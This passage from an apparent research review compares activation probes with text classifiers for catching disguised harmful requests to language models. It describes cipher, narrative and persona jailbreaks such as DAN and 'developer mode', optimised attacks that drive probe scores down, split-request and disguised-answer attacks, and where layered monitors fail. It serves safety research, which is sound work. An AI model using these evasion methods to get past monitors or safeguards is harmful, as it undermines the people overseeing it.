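There is also some reason to expect the opposite problem, in which a probe starts flagging encoded requests before the model can answer them. Youstra and colleagues found that models of around 8 billion parameters reason poorly in cipher, yet He and colleagues' probes did very well on a model of that size after it had learned the ciphers. Recognising that a message is about a biological weapon probably takes less decoding than giving competent help with one. The two groups trained their models differently, so this evidence is only suggestive.

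A direct test would be to save copies of a model at several stages as it learns a cipher. At each stage, researchers could measure how accurately the model decodes the cipher, how useful its answers are, and how many harmful requests a probe misses at a fixed threshold. They could also run the probe on harmless requests in the same cipher to measure false alarms.

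## Benchmarks that give probes and text classifiers the same disguised requests

To find out whether reading activations has any advantage over reading the text, researchers have to run both kinds of detector on the same prompts. In one large test on requests for help with cyberattacks, the better detector depended on the disguise. A probe on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer published jailbreaks than Gemini models prompted to judge harm. But on requests rewritten as narratives, the probe missed twice as many as the best of those models.

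### The Gemini study

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes on activations from a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's messages. The training data were 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 harmful conversations of several turns.

Every test set differed in some way from the training data. The harmful sets contained plain attacks, conversations that became malicious over several turns, attacks inside very long code inputs, published jailbreaks and narratives. The harmless sets included ordinary coding prompts and long code inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They also included security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

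The researchers made the 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of publicly available jailbreaks to plain attacks. They name only one example, a meaningless suffix found by automated search. Neither the main text nor the appendices list Base64, ciphers or any other encoding among the jailbreaks, so the results aren't evidence about encoded requests.

For the narrative set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each plain attack as a natural part of a story-like prompt. Rewriting can accidentally remove the harm, so an automated judge compared Gemini's answer to the narrative with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The researchers counted a rewrite as a successful attack only if it got past the monitor and the judge found Gemini's answer to the narrative at least as harmful as the other answer.

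It isn't clear how this check affects the published miss rates. The narrative set has 431 test prompts, and the miss rates for plain attacks fit a set of the same size, so the researchers don't seem to have discarded any failed rewrites. If they counted only narratives that produced a harmful answer as misses, the detectors let through even more narratives than the miss rates indicate. Otherwise, some of the narratives counted as misses may have been harmless.

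The researchers also don't specify which monitor the rewrites had to get past. They used an automated search to improve the rewriting instructions, which raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. If the monitor was a probe, the narratives may be unusually hard for probes, which could favor the text classifiers.

### Windows, maximums and thresholds

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a kind of attention probe. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then gives the token a value v and an attention weight α, which sets how much that value counts. An ordinary attention probe averages over the whole input, but the selected probe averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

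window score = (α₁v₁ + … + α₁₀v₁₀) / (α₁ + … + α₁₀)

Suppose a ten-token request follows 1,000 tokens of story. Each request token has a value of 4 and a weight of 10, and each story token has a value of −1 and a weight of 1. The weighted average over the whole input is (400 − 1,000) / (100 + 1,000), or about −0.55, while a window that covers only the request scores 4. On attacks hidden in long code inputs, the ordinary attention probe missed 87.88% and the selected probe missed 3.03%.

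Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long input has more chances to produce one high score by accident. If one harmless window in a million crossed the threshold, independently of the others, the probe would flag 0.05% of harmless 500-token prompts but 59% of harmless 900,000-token ones.

The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on separate validation prompts. They also used this error to set the threshold. It gives a weight of 50 to a false alarm on an ordinary harmless prompt, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a security question that resembles an attack. The validation prompts were short and undisguised, so the researchers did not adjust the threshold for stories.

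The text classifiers were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, all given the same prompt to detect cyber misuse. They return a decision instead of a score, so they have no threshold to set. The researchers tried eight other prompts, and none reduced both misses and false alarms.

### Opposite results for jailbreaks and narratives

These are the miss rates on the plain attacks and the two disguised sets:

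| Detector | Plain attacks | Published jailbreaks | Narrative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of plain attacks. The probe did better than all three prompted models on published jailbreaks but worse than all three on narratives. Of the 431 narrative prompts, the probe missed 183, Flash Lite (the weakest of the three there) missed 180, and Flash missed 89.

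The probe reads Flash's own activations, yet it passed many harmful narratives that Flash identified as harmful when asked directly. Flash's failure to identify harm therefore can't explain all of the probe's misses. Flash may identify the harm only when a prompt asks it to, in which case its activations while reading the request normally would contain less information about the harm. Or that information may be present in a form that this probe, trained without narratives, didn't learn to detect.

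The probe's 2.41% result on published jailbreaks isn't good evidence that it detected the harmful content of the disguised requests. The probe missed fewer jailbroken attacks than plain ones, so adding a jailbreak pushed some requests over the threshold, while Flash's miss rate hardly changed. The probe was probably reacting in part to the jailbreaks themselves, but the researchers didn't test this by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless prompts. This might not matter to a company, because honest users rarely add meaningless suffixes to their questions.

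The linear probe's 70.48% miss rate came mostly from taking the mean over all tokens, which diluted a usable signal in the activations. A second version, trained the same way but scored with a moving average like that of Cunningham and colleagues, missed only 2.95% of the published jailbreaks. It also raised far more false alarms, so some of its improvement came from flagging more requests overall.

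### The price of catching narratives

Several other probes missed far fewer narratives than the selected one. The table sets their miss rates beside two kinds of false alarm:

| Detector | Narratives missed | Security questions wrongly flagged | Long harmless inputs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 42.46% | 6.71% | 1.23% |
| Same design, scored by highest tokens | 22.97% | 12.75% | 1.85% |
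| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 27.61% | 5.37% | 1.72% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 14.15% | 16.78% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, scored by highest tokens | 3.94% | 17.45% | 43.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 20.65% | 14.09% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 33.87% | 6.71% | 0.2% |

The probe with the lowest narrative miss rate, 3.94%, would be unusable because it wrongly flagged 43.97% of the long harmless inputs and, in another test, 70.49% of harmless security conversations. It was trained as an ordinary attention probe, but in testing it summed only the highest value from each attention head, a separate set of learned weights.

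False alarms also explain part of Flash's lead over the selected probe. Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe, which suggests that it is more likely to flag anything about hacking. Pro is a fairer comparison because it flagged exactly as many of these questions as the probe. Pro still missed fewer narratives than the probe, but nearly twice as many plain attacks.

Two of the other probes come close to the prompted models. The selected design, when scored by its highest-scoring tokens instead of by windows, missed only ten more narratives than Flash and wrongly flagged slightly fewer security questions. The probe found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to improve computer programs, missed fewer narratives than Pro and wrongly flagged fewer security questions, but more long harmless inputs. The selected probe's results therefore probably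 understate how well probes can detect harmful requests in stories. However, choosing the best probe after seeing the test results would overstate it, especially since the results of the version scored by highest tokens varied a lot between training runs.

The researchers had little reason to select for performance on narratives, because narratives carry only about 4% of the weight in their overall test error. They also had no harmless narratives, such as a thriller scene about a hacker, so none of these figures measure how often a probe or a prompted model would flag a novelist's harmless request.

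### Sending uncertain cases to a text classifier

A prompted model costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two in a cascade. The probe scores every prompt, passes those at or below a lower threshold, and flags those at or above an upper one. A prompted Gemini model classifies the rest.

With Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower overall error than either detector alone. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and 3% in another. The gain is uncertain because the error bars overlap and the published error rates don't reproduce the overall scores. With the stated weights, those rates give about 4.2% for the selected probe and 3.1% for Flash, instead of the reported 2.64% and 2.04%.

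A cascade can't rescue a narrative that the probe scores as confidently harmless, because the text classifier never receives it. For example, take 100 harmful narratives and a text classifier that misses 20% of the ones it receives:

| | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the probe | 35 | 15 |
| Sent to the text classifier | 25 | 45 |
| Flagged by the probe | 40 | 40 |
| Missed by the text classifier | 5 | 9 |
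| Missed in total | 40 | 24 |

With the narrow band, the cascade would miss 35 harmful prompts even if its text classifier were perfect. Lowering the bottom threshold reduces these misses but sends more harmless prompts to the more compute-intensive model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a cascade made entirely of text classifiers.

It therefore matters how far below the threshold the 183 missed narratives scored, but the study doesn't give a narrative miss rate for the cascade. When the researchers gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favors a higher threshold, the selected design missed 69.61% of narratives instead of 42.46%. This suggests that many narratives score not far above the original threshold. If a similar number score just below it, the cascade would catch some of them. But a cascade tuned for the lowest overall error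 could still miss many narratives, because they count for so little in that error.

Other cascades have the same weakness. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) puts probes in front of prompted or fine-tuned language models, so it also relies on the probe for the first decision. The Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does the same, using the probe's score to determine what reaches the second stage. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the idea within a single probe, which calculates more complex terms only when the simple linear score is uncertain. It would never calculate those terms for a story with a confidently harmless linear score.

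One way around this would be to choose cases by something other than the harm score. A small classifier could detect fiction, which is easier than detecting harm, and send all of it to the prompted model. The compute required would depend on how much fiction a service's users write.

### Following the harm score through the layers

Another approach is to get more information out of the activations. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes HERALD, a detector that tracks how a prompt's harm score changes from layer to layer. The score at each layer is the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and a harmfulness direction specific to that layer. This direction is calculated to give less weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary a lot.

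HERALD then summarises the sequence of scores in seven numbers, including the final score, the total rise, the share of steps that go up, and the first layer where the score passes a set level. A very small neural network classifies the prompt from these numbers. Here are two invented prompts in a model with five layers:

| Prompt | Scores, first layer to last | Final score | Total rise | Steps upward |
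|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0.30, −0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |

A probe on the last layer can't tell these prompts apart, but HERALD can treat the steady rise of A as more suspicious.

The researchers trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and compared it with text classifiers on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. The two datasets draw on the same collection of real chatbot conversations, which may favor HERALD. They therefore added a test on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used strategies missing from it, including fictional framing and role-play with several characters. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes:

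| Detector | WildJailbreak | 412 unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HERALD on OLMo2-7B | 98.4 | 95.7 |
| HERALD on Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8 | 93.1 |
| HERALD on Mistral-7B | 94.3 | – |
| HERALD on Qwen3-8B | 92.1 | – |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

Two other text classifiers did much worse on WildJailbreak, scoring 66.1 and 58.3. The researchers claim that HERALD beat every text classifier on this benchmark with all four models, but their figures show this only for OLMo2. On the unfamiliar prompts, they claim a lead of roughly 2.5 to 3 points for OLMo2, but the figures show a lead of 0.9. With Llama, HERALD scored lower than both of the stronger text classifiers. HERALD therefore performs about as well as good dedicated text classifiers on these disguises, and which scores higher depends on the guarded model.

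The final score alone provides most of the trajectory's signal. On OLMo2, it reached an F1 of 96.3 on WildJailbreak, and adding the other six numbers raised F1 by about two points.

The paper's explanation for HERALD's success with jailbreaks is also doubtful. The paper proposes that jailbreaks hide their intent at first and reveal it gradually, which makes the score rise steadily through the layers. But the last token has access to the whole prompt at every layer, so the score needn't rise slowly just because the text reveals its purpose slowly. And in Llama, the score passed the set level around layer 7 on average for jailbreaks and around layer 14 for direct harmful requests. If jailbreaks hid the harm, we would expect the reverse. An early rise would make more sense if the directions had partly learned the style of jailbreaks, which may be easier to recognise than their purpose.

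HERALD let through about 99% of harmless prompts, but these were ordinary instructions, exam questions, maths and code. It would help to measure the false-alarm rate separately on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Recovering the request before judging it

Text classifiers can also do more than react to the surface of a prompt. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a defence that has a language model work out what the user is really asking before it judges the request. The "essence" in their "essence-driven" defence is a short description of the disguise rather than the request. For example, a user who poses as a chemist and one who poses as a security expert both use role-play to hide their purpose.

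The researchers first had a language model write such descriptions for known jailbreaks and stored them in a database. For a new prompt, the model writes a description, and the system retrieves up to five known jailbreaks with similar descriptions. The model then receives the prompt and these examples, with instructions to decode anything encoded, identify the actual question and judge it regardless of any fictional, educational or hypothetical framing.

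The tests covered eight groups of attacks, including role-play, nested stories, Morse code, Caesar ciphers, ROT13 and code completion. The harmless prompts were the alarming but safe questions of XSTest and ordinary instructions that the researchers had disguised in similar ways to the attacks. Most studies of probes lack this second control. These are the average results with Alibaba's Qwen-Plus as the model under attack:

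| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Essence-driven defence | 5.71% | 2.18% |
| Intention Analysis | 25.41% | 34.89% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.40% | 8.30% |

Intention Analysis also asks a language model to state the user's intent first, but gives it no examples of known disguises. It blocked about a third of the harmless prompts, so asking for the intent doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

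Recognising the disguise isn't enough either. When Xiang and colleagues removed the final judgement and blocked any prompt whose description closely matched a known jailbreak, 35.41% of attacks succeeded and the system blocked 36.29% of harmless prompts. Any detector of suspicious framing could have the same problem, whether it reads text or activations.

The defence depends heavily on the strength of the judging model. When Llama-3.1-8B replaced Qwen-Plus, 25.93% of attacks succeeded and the defence blocked 17.17% of harmless prompts. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better. The researchers acknowledge that the defence can't handle strategies missing from its database.

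These attack success rates can't be compared directly with miss rates. An attack that gets past the filter still fails if the chatbot refuses, so the success rate is likely to be lower than the filter's miss rate. The harmless instructions were everyday tasks unrelated to the subject matter of the attacks, which makes them easier to recognise as harmless than a crime writer's questions. Xiang and colleagues didn't test probes, but their defence shows that a text classifier that uses a capable model and the right instructions can handle many disguises without blocking every request that looks disguised.

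### When activations do better than text

Probes have the clearest advantage over small text classifiers on encoded requests that the guarded model can read. On such requests, OMNIGUARD did far better than Llama Guard 3, and Youstra and colleagues' fine-tuning monitor did far better than OpenAI's moderation service. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though, because the tests lacked harmless messages in cipher.

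Probes lose most of that advantage when compared with a strong prompted model. GPT-5.2 caught most encoded requests in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues without flagging harmless ones. In the fine-tuning study, the prompted Claude model did worse than the probe only on the cipher that hid its message in ordinary-looking text, where a reader has to notice that there is something to decode. Activations may help most with this kind of cipher, because a model trained on it processes the hidden message even if no one asks about it.

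Small text classifiers can process the wording of readable disguises, and comparisons between them and probes give mixed results. HERALD roughly tied with the best of these classifiers. Karne's probes and text classifiers were both weak on indirect wording, and in the comparison by He and colleagues, no method was consistently better across domains. The comparison of FrameShield with Llama Guard by Farzam and colleagues is too uneven to show which approach is better.

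For narratives, a strong prompted model is a better choice than a probe on current evidence. It can read the story as well as the guarded model can and is explicitly told to look for harm, while a probe depends on what the guarded model happened to represent as it prepared an ordinary answer. However, the prompted model's lead over the best probes is small and comes from one study of one kind of misuse. Those probes were trained on almost no stories, so training them on harmful and harmless fiction could change the result.

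## Tests under attacks that push probe scores down

The tests so far mostly ran detectors on a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it gets past the detector. The limited evidence suggests that harm probes perform poorly against such attacks. In the most detailed test, a probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts that an automated search built from them. Adding a text classifier helped far more than adding a second probe, though the benefit varied with the attack.

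### Three ways a score can fall

A disguise meant only to stop the model from refusing may also lower the probe's score, as persuasive rewrites did in the study by Zhao and colleagues. An attacker may also optimise a prompt specifically to lower the score. Someone who can train the model may change it so that its activations no longer reveal the harm. Research has shown that the last two methods can both work.

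These cases require different kinds of access. Anyone with an account can try to get past a chatbot's refusals, but optimising against a probe requires some knowledge of the probe, and changing the activations requires control over the model's training. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) similarly calls an attack adaptive only if it exploits knowledge of the monitor, not if it merely reacts to the model's refusals.

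### From 89 blocked requests to none

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safety training, then repeated the tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. Two of the safeguards were linear probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. The researchers set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

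These are the shares of 100 harmful requests that each probe blocked in three forms: plain, with a fixed meaningless suffix, and after a search that added readable framing:

| Prompts | Middle layer, Vicuna | Middle layer, Llama-2 | Early layer, Vicuna | Early layer, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89% | 94% | 21% | 44% |
| Fixed suffix | 22% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Search | 0% | 49% | 0% | 0% |

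On Vicuna, the mid-layer probe separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933. Three runs of the search produced 300 attacked prompts, which scored on average 66.4 points lower than the plain harmful ones. The highest score among them was −10.5, below the blocking threshold of −5.2. Lowering the threshold to catch them would have caused many false alarms, because they scored in the same range as harmless prompts. The existing threshold already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

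This attack optimised prompts against the probe and accepted only those that passed it, so the result of zero partly follows from this design. The more informative results are that the search found a passing prompt for every request and that 73% of the attempts produced harmful answers, compared with 74% when the model had no safeguard.

On Vicuna, a good part of the drop in probe scores was probably accidental, and the search may have needed almost no information about the probe. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the search with no safeguard and then tested the resulting prompts with the probe in place, harmful answers fell only from 76% to 75%. The probe also blocked just 30 of 800 prompts collected from eight searches, only one of which targeted it. The fixed suffix cut the probe's block rate from 89% to 22%.

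The probe's apparently stronger result on Llama-2 comes mostly from blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. For 48 of the 100 requests (49 in one of the study's tables), the search found no prompt that passed the probe, but it had obtained a harmful answer to only one of those 48 without any safeguard. Harmful answers were more common with the probe (30%) than without a safeguard (15%), but the comparison is unfair because searches against a safeguard continued from the undefended search's final prompts.

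The early-layer probe largely detected topic. It separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. The mid-layer probe also separated the two harmless collections fairly well, at 0.792, so its scores also partly reflected topic or style.

These are simple probes on two small, old models. A better probe might be harder to evade, but Kramár and colleagues, who used much more elaborate probes, write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

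### Why results on ordinary disguises don't carry over

A probe's miss rate on collected jailbreaks is an average over prompts other people wrote, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. The selected Gemini probe missed 2.41% of published jailbreaks. If each new prompt had an independent 2.41% chance of getting past it, an attacker who tried 100 prompts would have a 91% chance of at least one success. An attacker who used failed attempts to improve later prompts should need fewer tries.

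An attacker can also exploit the fact that a linear probe reads only one direction. Take the earlier toy probe, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and suppose that the model decides what to write using a different direction, (1, 2):

| Activation | Probe score | Value along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| (1, 2) | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

Moving from the first activation to the second changes the probe's score from clearly harmful to harmless, but leaves the information the model uses unchanged. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so this can happen in far more ways. But an attacker who can only change the text can't choose activations freely, which limits how far the toy case applies.

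Tests with ordinary disguises reveal little about this weakness. If activation along the probe's direction usually correlates with the information the model acts on, the probe will do well on jailbreaks that preserve that correlation. An attack optimised against the probe searches for prompts where the correlation fails.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows the same pattern in models that changed during training. The researchers used harm probes to train two open models, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals, to be harmless. When they kept the probes fixed, the models' answers stopped triggering them, yet an automated harm score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly trained probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations, but the old ones had become unreliable even though the training wasn't intended to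 evade them.

### Adding more probes

If one direction is too easy to evade, a developer could read several, which seems to help on fixed data. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction from a model. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse.

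More probes gave little protection when something was pushing their scores down. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 75% of attacks on Vicuna succeeded with both of their probes active, about the same as with no safeguard. In the training study, 16 fixed nonlinear probes on the same layer failed in much the same way as a single linear one. These results don't rule out that a large and varied set of probes would work better.

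### Pairing a probe with a text classifier

The best evidence for combining detectors also comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*. On the same exchanges, the scores of a probe and a small text classifier were less correlated than those of two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than a pair of text classifiers that required more compute. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the test data, which normally inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

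Nobody wrote these exchanges to fool the pair of detectors, although Anthropic later had people attack a full system built this way. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues warned that when two detectors make uncorrelated errors on fixed data, the gain from combining them may disappear if attackers can reliably avoid triggering the first. They also thought that probes could do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model being attacked.

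If a system averages the probe's score with a text classifier's, an attack on the probe can let through a prompt that the classifier alone would have flagged. Suppose the classifier gives a prompt a score of 4, an attack has pushed the probe's score down to −10, and the system flags anything above 0. The average is −3, so the prompt passes. Flagging a prompt when either detector fires would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

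In the layered-safeguards study, the text classifier, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, provided nearly all the protection, cutting attack success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second kind of attack, in which a language model rewrites the request. The guard model was much weaker against this rewording and let through 19% of attacks, even though the new attack made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. The mid-layer probe still contributed almost nothing. With the probe as the only safeguard, 21% of the new attacks succeeded, compared with 22% with no safeguard at all.

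### How far layered defences fail together

Two safeguards are most useful together when they fail on different prompts. If they let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is the correlation between their failures, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Two safeguards that each miss 20% would together miss 4% if φ were 0, but about 14% if φ were 0.62.

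Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a related correlation by attacking each safeguard separately and recording which of the 100 requests produced harmful answers. For the 15 pairs that didn't include the text classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, with the highest value for the two probes. These results don't show that any two safeguards share a particular blind spot, because two runs of the attack with no safeguard also agreed at 0.62 on average. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation.

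When every safeguard received the same 800 prompts, the two probes and two filters that look for unusual text each let at least 770 through to the model unchanged. Their failures were correlated simply because each safeguard blocked or changed so few prompts.

The researchers also attacked whole combinations of safeguards. The prediction in this table is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone:

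| Model | Safeguards | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best single safeguard | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Vicuna | Six, without the text classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% | 74% |
| Vicuna | All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% | 74% |
| Llama-2 | Six, without the text classifier | 1% | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama-2 | All seven | 0.3% | 0% | 1% | 15% |

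Chance probably explains much of the gap between prediction and measurement, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. The search doesn't succeed on the same requests every time, so a request can count as protected just because one of several runs happened to fail. For two undefended runs, with 74% success in each and a φ of 0.62, the formula above gives 67%. This matches the prediction for the two probes, which suggests that the probes had no measurable effect together. A developer should still attack the complete system instead of combining results for its parts.

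Stacking all seven safeguards also made Vicuna nearly useless for sensitive topics. The system refused 83% of the benchmark's 100 harmless prompts and 99.5% of 400 from OR-Bench, up from 8% and 16% for the model alone. Much of this increase probably came from safeguards that change what the model generates. A prompt that encourages refusal, used alone, raised the refusal rate on the benchmark's harmless prompts to 39%, compared with 26% for the mid-layer probe alone.

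The results may not apply to stronger detectors used together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which appears to discuss an earlier version of the study, points out that only one of the seven safeguards was a language model judging harm. The tests therefore can't show whether two good text classifiers would fail on the same prompts, or how much a well-trained probe would add to them.

### Retraining on failures

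Developers can also retrain a probe on the kinds of prompts it gets wrong. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested this on detectors that flag harmful requests before an AI agent acts on them. The researchers added 296 harmless requests to the training data, written on the same topics as the harmful ones but with aims such as education or fact-checking. The retrained probe caught 98.4% to 100% of the harmful requests at a 5% false-alarm rate. Neither detector was under attack, and a classifier that saw only the text did equally well, so the result supports training on harder examples more than it supports using probes.

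Refitting also helped when the model was changing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, the models became much less harmful when the researchers kept updating the probes during training. New linear probes on the finished models detected harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Developers can therefore probably recover much of the lost signal by refitting a probe after each change to a model. But the test used ordinary harmful and harmless answers from the same source as the probes' training data, so it doesn't show how well the new probes would detect disguised requests.

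The benefit of retraining against optimised prompts is harder to judge, because the attacker can search for new prompts once the probe has changed. None of these studies retrained a probe on prompts that had evaded it and then repeated the attack. That experiment would show whether the second search takes more attempts than the first, and how many more harmless prompts the retrained probe flags.

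## Evidence from deployed systems and real traffic

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run probes on live chatbot traffic, so they could in principle see how well probes detect the disguises people actually use. Their published results are encouraging but limited. Anthropic's production system, which uses a probe to screen every exchange, refused only 0.05% of real queries, and attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. But no developer seems to have published a miss rate for role-play, fiction or encoded requests, and one can't be calculated from either of these figures.

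### The disguises people use

The best counts of real jailbreaks are old. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' own labels. They then grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording and examined the 11 groups with at least nine prompts.

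Most of the 11 groups rely on a persona, a special mode or a fictional setting. In the earliest and most widespread group, users tell ChatGPT to become DAN ("do anything now"), a character who doesn't have to follow rules. In others, users claim that a developer mode is active, set up a fictional world, or ask for every answer as a narrative. As the researchers describe them, none of the groups relies mainly on Base64 or a cipher.

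Other collections from the period are similar. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted 448 prompts from forums, websites and Discord into ten patterns. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attack types, describes most of these as pretexts, personas or ways of forcing the form of the output. The pattern closest to encoding is translation into an uncommon language. *JailbreakLens* (2024) lists character role-play, "assumed responsibility" and pretending to be a superior model as the most common strategies in its collection.

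Forum posts are an imperfect guide to traffic because they don't show how many people use a shared template. They may also underrepresent encoding, since someone who encodes a request with an online tool has no template to share. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead extracted tactics from queries that users had sent. It found changes in style, formatting, genre and context, including content warnings and harm presented as humour. On average, these queries combined more tactics than the prompts from several automated attacks, so a test that applies one disguise at a time may be easier than real use.

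No comparable breakdown by disguise seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks in online communities and traced 42.9% of newly seen ones to Discord, but that figure doesn't show which disguises are common. The mix may also have changed as safeguards improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to hide both the request and the answer, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play and meaningless suffixes. The researchers chose these for breadth, so the proportion that use ciphers doesn't indicate how common ciphers are in ordinary traffic. Ciphers would plausibly become more common, though, once attackers have to get past a classifier as well as the model's own refusals.

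The average jailbreak in the forum prompts collected by Shen and colleagues had 555 tokens, about 1.5 times the length of an ordinary prompt. A 20-token request added to a template of that length makes up about 3.5% of the message, so a probe that averages over all tokens would severely dilute the request's signal. Measured by text embeddings, most of the jailbreaks were also close in meaning to harmless prompts about games, players and stories. Harmless requests for a chatbot to play a game character could therefore cause many false alarms.

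Results on well-known prompts also go out of date quickly. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

### Split requests and disguised answers

Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one text classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that got past it. Reconstruction attacks split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering them through a computer program, and have the model put them back together. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

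A classifier that sees only the answer may lack the information to recognise the disguise. As a harmless example, suppose a user tells the chatbot to call yeast "confetti" and then asks for a recipe. The answer says to stir the confetti into warm water and wait ten minutes. Nothing in that answer shows that it is about baking, but the prompt makes the meaning clear.

Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and then keeps evaluating the prompt and answer together as the model writes. This also helps with split requests, because the pieces often come together only when the model starts to answer, and the reassembled text tends to look like the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. A probe that runs during the answer has the same advantage without processing the text again, since the activations already reflect the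 earlier text.

Both kinds of disguise make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one attack that combined splitting with a disguised answer and 49% under another. The lower score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gap between the two attacks is more worrying than either score, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less.

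### A probe on every exchange

The production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

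final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, and the system refuses when the final score is above 0. If the classifier's score is 4, the final score is 1.1 + 1.8 = 2.9, and the system refuses. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer continues.

The way Anthropic trains the probe is well suited to disguises that become visible late. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Ordinary training would penalise it for giving a low score to the harmless opening of an exchange that later turns harmful. The researchers avoid this by weighting the error at each position t:

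wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

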